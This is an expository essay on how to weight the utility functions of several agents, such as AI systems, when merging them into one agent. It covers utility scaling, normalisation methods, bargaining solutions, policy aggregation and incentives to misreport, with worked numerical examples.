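Doubling A's utilities and halving A's weight leaves the merged agent's decisions unchanged. "Equal weights" therefore doesn't determine a decision until the scale of each agent's utilities is fixed. In the running example, where *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0.7, 0.7) and *c* = (0, 1), equal weights select the compromise *b*. If we triple A's utilities, which changes none of A's preferences, equal weights select A's favourite outcome, *a*, which now scores 3 against 2.8 for *b*.

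The founders could instead choose units that make every weight equal to 1. They would still face the same decision, but they would make it by choosing units instead of weights. The philosopher Jake Nebel describes a view of this kind from John Broome's book *Weighing Goods*. According to Broome, when we judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we are also judging that it is the greater benefit. On this view, weighing people and comparing their utilities are the same ethical judgement.

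Founders who want to avoid comparing units have to give up some other property, such as independence. d'Aspremont and Mongin prove that a ranking of utility lists satisfies independence exactly when it satisfies the Invariance axiom described earlier. That axiom covers a change of unit only if the change is the same for everyone, so the ranking may change when only A's unit does. If a weighted sum gives positive weight to both A and another agent, a large enough change to A's unit reverses some trade-off between them. Changing A's unit doesn't affect the ranking given by the geometric mean, but that ranking violates independence.

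The same ambiguity affects a common objection to adding utilities, which is that a "utility monster", a being that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else, would receive them all. A comment on the LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* replies that an AI combining people's preferences can multiply the monster's utility function by a small coefficient. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) Harsanyi's theorem permits the small coefficient because it accepts any weights. But the theorem does not determine whether the being is a monster, because the being's utilities have no size relative to other people's until someone chooses a scale.

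### Weights and outcomes

Even with fixed units, weights and outcomes do not match one to one. In the money example, with B's weight at 1, every weight on A below 1 gives (0, 1). At exactly 1, all points on the straight part of the frontier tie, so as A's weight passes 1, A gains half a unit and B loses half a unit. Each weight between 1 and 3 gives a different point on the arc, and every weight above 3 gives (0.75, 0), where B has nothing left to give.

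Each corner of the Pareto frontier is optimal for a range of weights, while all the points on a flat part are optimal at a single ratio of weights. With two agents and finitely many outcomes, the frontier consists only of corners and flat parts, so the outcome changes only when the ratio crosses a threshold. It then jumps from one end of a flat part to the other, so longer flat parts produce bigger jumps. A set with thousands of outcomes close to a smooth curve has thousands of thresholds, but crossing any one of them changes the agents' utilities only slightly.

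This limits what an observer can learn from the merged agent's behaviour. If it chooses *b* in the running example, A's share of the total weight could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, so a unit of A's utility might count for less than half as much as a unit of B's, or more than twice as much. Seeing the agent make the same choice again does not narrow this range.

A tester who can change the options can learn more. Suppose the merged agent must choose between *a* and a lottery that gives *b* with probability 2/3 and *c* with probability 1/3. If A's weight is w and B's is 1 − w, *a* scores w and the lottery scores

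2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × (1 − w) = 0.8 − w/3.

These are equal at w = 0.6, so an agent that picks *a* has a weight on A of at least 0.6. Changing the odds changes this threshold. The method works because the running example meets the condition for unique weights from the section on Harsanyi's theorem. Where that condition fails, no test can determine all the weights.

On a flat part of the frontier, by contrast, the weights don't determine the outcome. A founder who knows that A's weight is exactly 0.7 still doesn't know whether B will get 0, 0.7 or something in between.

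### Whether the gap is a defect

One answer is that Pareto optimality was never meant to settle who gets what. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, attributes a similar position to the economist Lionel Robbins. On this view, economists can recommend a policy that is better for some people and worse for none. If no option has that advantage over the others, the choice between them is political, and economists have no special authority over it.

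jessicata made a related point about the word "utilitarianism" in abramdemski's post. Utilitarians usually hold that equal benefits count equally, whoever receives them, and the complete class argument implies nothing of the kind. abramdemski edited the post to make this clear. Fleurbaey and Mongin likewise concede that their defence of Harsanyi's theorem as an argument for utilitarianism does not establish equal weights.

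The other answer is that nobody can build a merged agent until a and b have values. Commenters on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* discussed two agents with goals like those of the paperclip and staple AIs described earlier, each with a 30% chance of winning if they fight over the universe. One suggested that the agents agree on a point on the frontier, then toss coins to decide which merged agent to build. The person who replied agreed that this works technically, but objected that the original agents "do all the work" of choosing the outcome and that the merged agent doesn't embody their joint preferences.

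In this example, if each agent values success at 1 and failure at 0, the fight is worth 0.3 to each. A lottery that gives paperclips any probability from 30% to 70% leaves neither agent worse off than the fight. All these lotteries are Pareto-optimal, but each agent's expected utility ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 across them, so Pareto-optimality alone doesn't determine which one to use.

The second answer matters more for founders. Robbins's economist can decline to recommend anything, but a merged agent that maximises a weighted sum acts on some ratio of weights, whether or not anyone chose it. A merged agent that leaves some pairs of options unranked, as Danan and colleagues allow, only postpones the problem, because it needs another rule to choose between them.

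The theory allows weights that favour one person over another, but it excludes weights that change with the subject of the decision. In an example from the same comment thread, Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. Suppose the merged agent doubles Alice's weight on breast cancer, which mostly affects women, and doubles Bob's on prostate cancer. The prostate cancer cure then scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cancer cure scores 30 + 150 = 180, so the merged agent picks the prostate cancer cure, although both people prefer the breast cancer cure.

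### Rough comparisons

The founders may be able to narrow the choice without agreeing on an exact ratio. Pivato points out that some comparisons between people seem easy. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe, and Juan and his family are suffering in a concentration camp, few people would deny that Zara is better off. Comparing two people in similar circumstances is much harder.

In *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) studies a planner who ranks two options only when every weighting in a set ranks them the same way, as the merged agent does in Danan and colleagues' theorem. With two agents, A and B, the planner's rankings depend only on the lowest and highest acceptable ratios of A's weight to B's. The planner does not rule out a point on a smooth part of the frontier if the utility B gains per unit A gives up lies between these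 two ratios.

Suppose the founders agree only that a unit of A's utility counts for at least half as much as a unit of B's, and at most twice as much. The effect depends on the shape of the frontier:

| Feasible set | What survives |
|---|---|
| Running example | only *b* |
| Quarter disc | the arc from (0.447, 0.894) to (0.894, 0.447), about 41% of the frontier |
| One unit of a good, with utility equal to share | every division |

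In the running example, the rates along the two flat parts are 3/7 and 7/3, both outside the bounds, so the founders can disagree by a factor of four about the right ratio and still agree on the outcome. When they divide a good, the rate is 1 everywhere, so the same bounds exclude nothing, whereas bounds of 1.1 and 2 would give A everything. Weak assumptions therefore "can select relatively small subsets of the Pareto frontier", as Pivato (2009) claims, but they don't always do so.

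A footnote in Pivato's 2010 paper requires every line that touches the frontier at a corner to have a slope within the bounds, but one line with such a slope is enough. The footnote's stricter test would reject every outcome, even *b*, which has the highest weighted sum for every acceptable ratio.

The same paper proves that any ranking meeting three conditions must agree with the rough comparisons in this way. Here is the argument for two people.

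1. By anonymity, it makes no difference if A and B exchange situations. A situation includes everything about a person's life, including their personality and tastes.
2. By independence, a plan X is then exactly as good as a fair coin toss between X and X with the situations exchanged.
3. In this toss, A and B face the same lottery, an even chance of either situation. The same is true for any other plan Y.
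4. If the rough comparisons rank the lottery from X above the lottery from Y, X's lottery is better for both people. By the Pareto principle, the planner must prefer X.

Much here depends on anonymity, which requires people in the same situation to count equally. Founders may reject it, for example if one contributes most of the resources and demands a greater weight in return. The bounds then have to cover disagreement about how much each founder should count, as well as uncertainty about units.

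Pivato's papers also consider a planner who believes that an exact comparison of people's utilities exists but doesn't know what it is. Under the 2010 paper's axioms, the planner adds up people's expected utilities, averaging over the possible comparisons. This requires a common scale for those comparisons. Suppose a unit of A's utility is equally likely to be worth half a unit of B's or two units. If we hold B's unit fixed, A's average weight is 1.25 and B's is 1. If we hold A's unit fixed, A's weight is 1 and B's average is 1.25. The same evidence therefore favours A or B depending on whose unit we hold fixed.

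Other rough comparisons concern how well off people are, not how much they gain. Pivato considers agents whose utilities have the same unit but whose zeros may differ by up to some amount δ. On the busy day on the shared machine, A's utility is twice its share and B's equals its share. Giving B the whole day yields utilities of (0, 1) for A and B, and giving A 65% of it yields (1.3, 0.35). In the second outcome, A is better off than B was in the first, and B is better off than A was, both by more than 0.2. So if δ is 0.2 and it doesn't matter who occupies which position, the second outcome is better. With this δ, the test rejects every full division that gives A less than about 0.27 units of utility. It rejects nothing on the frontier of the running example, which is symmetric between A and B.

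If the founders also give priority to whoever is worse off, only Pareto-optimal points where the two utilities differ by at most δ remain. In the running example, these are the points from (0.56, 0.76) through *b* to (0.76, 0.56). This narrow range depends on an egalitarian value judgement as well as on the comparison. Pivato (2015) returns to comparisons of gains in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, starting from judgements that one person's change of circumstances is a greater gain than another's.

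Founders can also build up the weights from agreements between pairs. Pivato describes work by the game theorists Baucells and Shapley on groups that follow an extended Pareto rule. Under this rule, if two groups with no member in common each rank X at least as high as Y, so does the combined group. If A and B agree that A's weight should be twice B's, and B and C agree that B's should be three times C's, the three together must use weights in the ratio 6:3:1. A weighted sum of n agents' utilities has n − 1 free ratios, so n − 1 such agreements are enough if they connect all the agents. If B and C can agree only that B's weight should be between two and four times C's, A's weight must be between four and eight times C's.

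## Methods for choosing the weights

Founders who can't agree on a ratio of weights may still agree on a procedure that produces one. Most proposals put every utility function on a common scale and add the results, so the choice of scale determines the weights. Others take the weights from the outcome of a bargain, or replace utilities with a measure that has no units.

### Equal ranges

The simplest method gives every agent's utilities the same range. Agent i's weight is

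w_i = 1 / (max u_i − min u_i),

where the maximum and minimum are taken over the available options. Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism. In the running example both ranges are 1, so the weights are equal and the merged agent picks *b*.

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives the rule from weakened versions of the axioms in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow showed that no rule for combining rankings can respect unanimous preferences, avoid dictatorship and ignore irrelevant alternatives, meaning preferences about options that are not available. Dhillon and Mertens mainly relaxed the last condition, so that the group's ranking can depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another.

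*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* points out that Arrow also implicitly assumed that removing an option from the menu never changes the group's ranking of the rest. It proves that relaxing either assumption slightly is enough. If the ranking is allowed to depend on the menu, the rule scales each agent's utilities over the menu. If the ranking is allowed to depend on preferences about options outside the menu, the rule scales them over everything that could conceivably be on a menu.

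The proof that the weights are equal uses options that are best for one agent and worst for every other agent, such as *a* and *c*. If the merged agent treats agents alike and ignores option labels, it must be indifferent between *a* and *c*, so on the 0-to-1 scale w_A × 1 = w_B × 1. If the menu has no such options, the proof adds them and shows that adding them does not change how the other options rank.

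Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add one axiom to Harsanyi's. They measure the strength of an agent's preference by the equivalent change in its probability of getting its best outcome rather than its worst. A is indifferent between *b* and a 70% chance of *a* with *c* otherwise, so its preference for *b* over *c* has strength 0.7. Their axiom says that if two agents have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, the group is indifferent too. The two agents have opposite preferences of strength 1 between *a* and *c*, so the axiom again gives them equal weights.

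Karni and Weymark treat people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They present this as an ethical judgement and don't claim to have discovered how much welfare anyone gets. They admit that their arguments for using probabilities to measure the strength of preferences are contentious. Their rule gives the same utility range to a founder who would be almost equally happy with any outcome and to one whose survival is at stake. Someone who rejects the ethical judgement will see that as the rule's main fault.

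### Options that nobody would choose

Suppose someone adds to the running example an option *e* = (−2, 0). Nobody would choose it, because *c* is better for both agents. But A's range is now 3, so the weights are 1 for A and 3 for B:

| Option | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| *b* = (0.7, 0.7) | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| *c* = (0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| *e* = (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |

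Adding *e*, an option that would hurt only A if chosen, makes the merged agent switch from *b* to *c*, and A loses everything. B therefore has a reason to get *e* onto the menu. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024) reports that Arrow called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because of this kind of dependence on the menu.

Options that nobody will choose can also carry information the merged agent needs. *Putting Context* borrows an example from Pearce about five children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If x and y are the only options, each child assigns 0 to the worse one and 1 to the better one, so total utility is 4 for x and 1 for y. If we add four options, in each of which a different healthy child dies instead, the difference between 1,000 and 1,001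 toys becomes tiny on those children's scales, because the scales now include their own deaths. Total utility is then nearly 5 for y and still 4 for x.

One reply to Arrow is therefore to fix a very broad list of options from the start. According to Gonczarowski and Segev, Dhillon and Mertens assume that the list includes each person's best and worst alternatives in a "universal" set. If *e* was always on that list, adding it to today's menu changes nothing. But somebody has to decide how bad the worst conceivable outcome is for each founder, and the weights depend heavily on that decision.

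Some settings have natural limits. In an example from *Putting Context*, a firm with no production costs can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. The table gives each group's surplus, the most its members would have paid minus what they pay.

| | Separate prices | One price | If the good were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 | $40,000 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 | $245,000 |

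Adding up dollars favours a single price, by $82,500 to $71,250. Dividing each group's surplus by what it would get from a free good gives both groups 0.25 under separate prices, and gives students about 0.06 and adults about 0.33 under a single price. With equally large groups, adding these scores favours separate prices. The dollar total would be a good guide if the adults compensated the students, but they usually don't.

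Gonczarowski and Segev propose instead measuring each agent's range only over the Pareto frontier. Since *e* is not on the frontier, adding it leaves the weights equal, and the merged agent still chooses *b*. They show that six axioms determine this scale and a measure of inefficiency based on it, up to one overall unit. The measure is the average loss per agent compared with the best option, which in the running example is 0 for *b* and 0.2 for *a*. They also use the measure to assess random serial dictatorship, a way of allocating objects without money. No mechanism that uses only rankings and gives nobody a reason to lie has a worst-case loss more than 28% lower than that of random serial dictatorship.

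The remedy works for *e*, but an option that is barely on the frontier can have the same effect. Suppose the new option is (−2, 1.01), which gives B a hundredth of a unit more than *c* does. It is Pareto-optimal, so A's range is 3 and B's is 1.01. The weights are about 1 and 2.97, and the merged agent chooses *c* again.

The bargaining version of the rule removes every option that gives any agent less than the disagreement point does. If disagreement gives both agents 0, this excludes both *e* and (−2, 1.01). The weights then depend on the disagreement point, which creates other problems.

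### Equal spreads

The same difficulty arises for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, describes someone who gives some credence to average utilitarianism and some to total utilitarianism. If they add up expected values, the total view tends to determine the choice because the utilities it assigns grow with the population. A third theory, which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population, would dominate both even if it were extremely unlikely to be true.

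Armstrong's scheme treats each utility function as a random variable. It draws a policy at random, normally with equal probability for each, and looks at the agent's expected utility under that policy. It then divides the utility function by some measure of how far these values spread out. Variance normalisation, for example, uses

w_i = 1 / (standard deviation of u_i).

A companion post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, lists continuity and symmetry among the properties that all the methods share. In the running example, if we count *a*, *b* and *c* as the three policies, A and B have the same spread on every measure, so each method gives equal weights. The methods part ways once *e* joins the list:

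| What the method makes equal for all agents | A's share of the weight after *e* is added | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| distance from worst to best (min-max) | 0.25 | *c* |
| distance from average to best (mean-max) | 0.35 | *b* |
| distance from worst to average (min-mean) | 0.18 | *c* |
| standard deviation (variance) | 0.27 | *c* |
| average gap between two random policies (mean difference) | 0.28 | *c* |

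Armstrong finds mean-max the most appealing, because an agent's job is to improve on a random policy. He doubts that the worst possible outcome should matter, since letting it matter seems to invite extortion. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues instead for variance normalisation, as the method that most plausibly gives everyone an equal say.

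All the methods except min-max are sensitive to duplicates. If the list contains *a* three times instead of once, the average policy is better for A and worse for B, so A's distance from average to best falls to 0.26 and B's rises to 0.66. Mean-max then gives A a 0.72 share of the weight, and the merged agent chooses *a*. Variance normalisation changes less in this example, giving A a share of 0.52. With both methods, the weights depend on how finely someone has divided the same possibilities.

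Variance is also sensitive to irrelevant information. Suppose that half the time the merged agent faces a choice worth 0 or 1 to A and nothing to B, and the other half it faces a similar choice that matters only to B. A and B have equal variances. Now let policies also depend, when the choice matters to A, on whether a distant star looks redder or bluer than expected, with equal chances. A random policy will often get A's choice right for one colour and wrong for the other, so A's expected utility is more often near the middle. Its variance halves, and A's weight rises by 41%, although the star's colour affects neither agent's utility. The mean difference has the same flaw, but min-max and the two methods based on the distance to the average do not.

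Armstrong concludes that min-max, which he calls the "dumbest" method, has surprisingly good formal properties. However, no method of this kind satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives unless it makes one utility function a dictator.

A commenter on the post suggested making a dollar worth the same to every theory. Money is a natural unit when utilities measure what people would pay, which is one case where Peitler recommends the ordinary sum. But the commenter soon noticed a problem. If each agent gets less from every further dollar, an agent with little money values a dollar highly, so that agent must get a low weight to make a dollar worth the same to everyone. The resulting weights make the present division of money the best one, so founders who adopt them endorse whatever division they started with.

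### Weights from a bargain

Instead of scaling each utility function separately, the founders can find the outcome of a bargain and read the weights off it, as in the first design that Wei Dai considered. If every agent gains over the disagreement point d, the Nash solution gives the weights

w_i = 1 / (u_i − d_i).

With disagreement at (0, 0), both agents gain 0.7 at *b*, so the weights are equal.

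The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every agent the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. For two agents, we find the highest utility each could get without pushing the other below its disagreement utility, then draw a line from the disagreement point to the point where both agents get those maxima. The solution is where this line crosses the Pareto frontier. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the line runs to (1, 1) and crosses the frontier at *b*.

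Gonczarowski and Segev distinguish the two solutions by how irrelevant options affect them. Alvin Roth showed in 1977 that removing unchosen options never changes Nash's solution as long as the disagreement point stays the same, but that this is true of Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution only if the highest utility each agent could get also stays the same.

With three agents, the line can leave the feasible set at a point that is not Pareto-optimal. Suppose two outcomes give the agents utilities of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the agents can use lotteries or discard utility, and disagreement gives everyone 0. The line towards (1, 1, 1) leaves the feasible set at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), although (0.5, 0.5, 1) is available and better for the third agent. We can fix this by raising the utility of any agent who can still gain, as Garrabrant's tie-breaking rule does.

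All bargaining methods depend heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose A could get 0.6 alone, while B would still get 0. The next table adds two rules. The first maximizes the relative utilitarian sum over the options that give each agent at least its disagreement utility. The second gives the agents equal gains. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld) recommends weights with this aim for agents who cooperate without communicating.

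| Rule | Utilities of A and B | Chance of *a* (otherwise *b*) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarian sum | (0.7, 0.7) | 0% |
| Nash | (0.8, 0.467) | 33% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.823, 0.414) | 41% |
| Equal gains | (0.88, 0.28) | 60% |

The last three outcomes lie on the segment from *a* to *b*, so they all yield the same weights, 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Every point on the segment has the same weighted sum under these weights, so the founders must also tell the merged agent the odds or hold the lottery themselves. The relative utilitarian sum gives A a share of only 0.65, so it still selects *b*. The equal-gains rule requires a common unit of utility, as Oesterheld acknowledges, but the other rules don't.

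The rules can give different results even with the same disagreement point. *Putting Context* gives an example in which the first person's utility is 1 − x and the second's is x^0.4, for some x between 0 and 1, and disagreement gives both 0. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives each person about 0.65. Nash's gives them 0.71 and 0.61, and the relative utilitarian sum gives them 0.78 and 0.54.

If weights come from a bargain, each founder has a reason to change the disagreement point before the bargain begins. It can improve its own fallback, as A did above, or threaten the other founder. Suppose A can commit to a fight that would leave A at −0.2 and B at −2 if they don't agree. With that disagreement point, the Nash solution is about (0.829, 0.4), which is better for A than the bargain it gets with a fallback of 0.6. A gains 0.129 over *b* without carrying out the threat, just because it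 could do more harm than it would suffer.

So it matters who decides what counts as disagreement. A common suggestion for the disagreement point is the utility that each agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. This doesn't remove threats, because B can guarantee itself less if A can hurt it. The founders could instead ignore any action whose only purpose is to harm another founder, though they may disagree about which actions those are. Or they could choose a fallback that doesn't depend on anyone's power, such as dividing resources equally or adopting the favourite outcome of a founder drawn at random. In the running example, the random draw gives a disagreement point of (0.5, 0.5), and both bargaining solutions then select *b*. But a strong founder may refuse to negotiate from a fallback that is worse for it than walking away.

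### Ranking policies by volume

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids using utility units. It considers an AI system that serves several people with different reward functions in the same environment. Adding these rewards would require a common unit, and observing people's behavior cannot reveal one.

They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. With finitely many states and actions, these descriptions fill a polygon or its higher-dimensional counterpart, in which they can measure volumes. An agent's score for a policy is

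F_i(policy) = the fraction of that volume taken up by policies that agent i likes no better.

If we treat the running example as one decision, a policy assigns probabilities to *a*, *b* and *c*, and the possible policies fill a triangle. A and B each rank *b* above 70% of these policies. The score of *a* is 1 for A and 0 for B.

The researchers adapt several voting rules to these scores. One maximises the lowest score, and they call the result max-quantile fair. Another, based on the Borda count, maximises the sum of the scores. Both rules select *b* here.

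There is always a policy that scores at least 1/e, about 37%, for every agent. The proof uses the centre of mass of the set of policies. By a theorem of Branko Grünbaum, any straight cut through the centre of mass of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. Every agent's indifference line through that point is such a cut, so every agent likes at least 37% of policies no better than the central one. The guarantee can't be improved in general. If three agents each want a different one of three actions, no policy gives all of them a score above 4/9.

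The central policy does not take the agents' preferences into account, so in practice an algorithm searches for the highest score that all agents can reach at the same time. If several policies reach it, the algorithm picks the one with the highest total reward, which ensures Pareto optimality. This tie-breaking step is the only one that depends on the units in which each agent's reward is measured.

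In a simulation, a system could inspect one of five warehouses at a time to prevent incidents, and the agents cared about different warehouses. The table shows the results for five agents who each cared about one warehouse, averaged over ten versions of the environment. A lower Gini index means more equal results. The Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the agents' rewards, scaled to a range of 0 to 1.

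| Rule | Gini index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.439 | 0.050 |
| Help the worst-off first | 0.286 | 0.221 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 |

With ten agents who cared about random sets of warehouses, max-quantile again gave the most equal results, and Borda had slightly higher Nash welfare. The sum did badly largely because the researchers gave the agents rewards on different scales and added them without rescaling. They did not test a sum of rewards scaled from 0 to 1, so the experiment shows that ignoring units leads to worse results, but not that volumes work better than relative utilitarianism.

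Using volumes reduces the dependence on irrelevant options but doesn't remove it either. When *e* is added to the running example, max-quantile moves from *b* to a lottery with about a 12% chance of *c*, whereas min-max moves to *c* itself. Listing an option twice also changes the result. If *a* is duplicated, A's favourite outcome takes up more of the policy space, so *b* beats only 49% of policies for A but 91% for B. Max-quantile then gives *a* a chance of about 26%. Describing the same environment with a different list of actions may therefore lead to a different policy.

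Some of these rules are also hard to compute. Alamdari and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to approximate the greatest number of agents who can all get their favourite outcome from one policy. They use mixed-integer programming, a standard method for problems with yes-or-no choices, and say that going beyond thousands of agents, states and actions will need further advances.

### Incentives to misreport

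All of these methods depend on the agents' reported utilities, and the agents may lie. If A multiplies all its reported utilities by a thousand, it dominates an ordinary sum but gains nothing once every report is scaled to the same range, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out. Lies about the relative value of outcomes still work. When *e* is available, honest reports lead the min-max rule to choose *c*, which gives A nothing. If A claims that *c* is as bad as *e*, the scaled totals are 1 for *a*, 1.6 for *b* and 1 for *c*, so the merged agent picks *b* and A gets 0.7.

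The report that serves A best depends on the method. Suppose there are many other agents whose reports A can't predict, so that giving an option a little more support raises its chance of winning roughly in proportion. Under the min-max rule, A should give full support to every option it likes better than average and none to the rest. In the original example, it would report *b* as equal to *a*. Under variance normalisation, such extreme reports have a larger spread and so get a lower weight. The best way to use a fixed amount of spread is to support each option in proportion to its true distance from A's average, which means telling the truth. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with showing that variance normalisation resists lying in this sense. This protection no longer holds when A knows what the others will report.

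Bargaining rewards a founder for understating how much it values the compromise, *b*. With disagreement at (0, 0), if A reports that *b* is worth only 0.4 to it, the Nash solution is a lottery with a one-sixth chance of *a* and a five-sixths chance of *b*. This raises A's true expected utility from 0.7 to 0.75 and lowers B's to 0.583. If B also reports 0.4, *b* appears worse for both founders than a coin toss between *a* and *c*, so the merged agent tosses the coin and each founder's expected utility is 0.5.

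Alamdari and colleagues expect that no reasonable version of their method is immune to lying, by analogy with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which rules out voting systems that are both reasonable and safe from strategic votes. They suggest that manipulation would be difficult in practice if the system learned people's rewards by watching them act. A liar would have to act for some time as if it wanted something else, in a way that made the system infer rewards leading to a better policy for the liar. If the founders are programs that can show one another their code, they could prevent false reports by inspecting each other's utility functions directly. But a program that can rewrite its own goals could adopt an exaggerated utility function before the merger, and its report would then be true.
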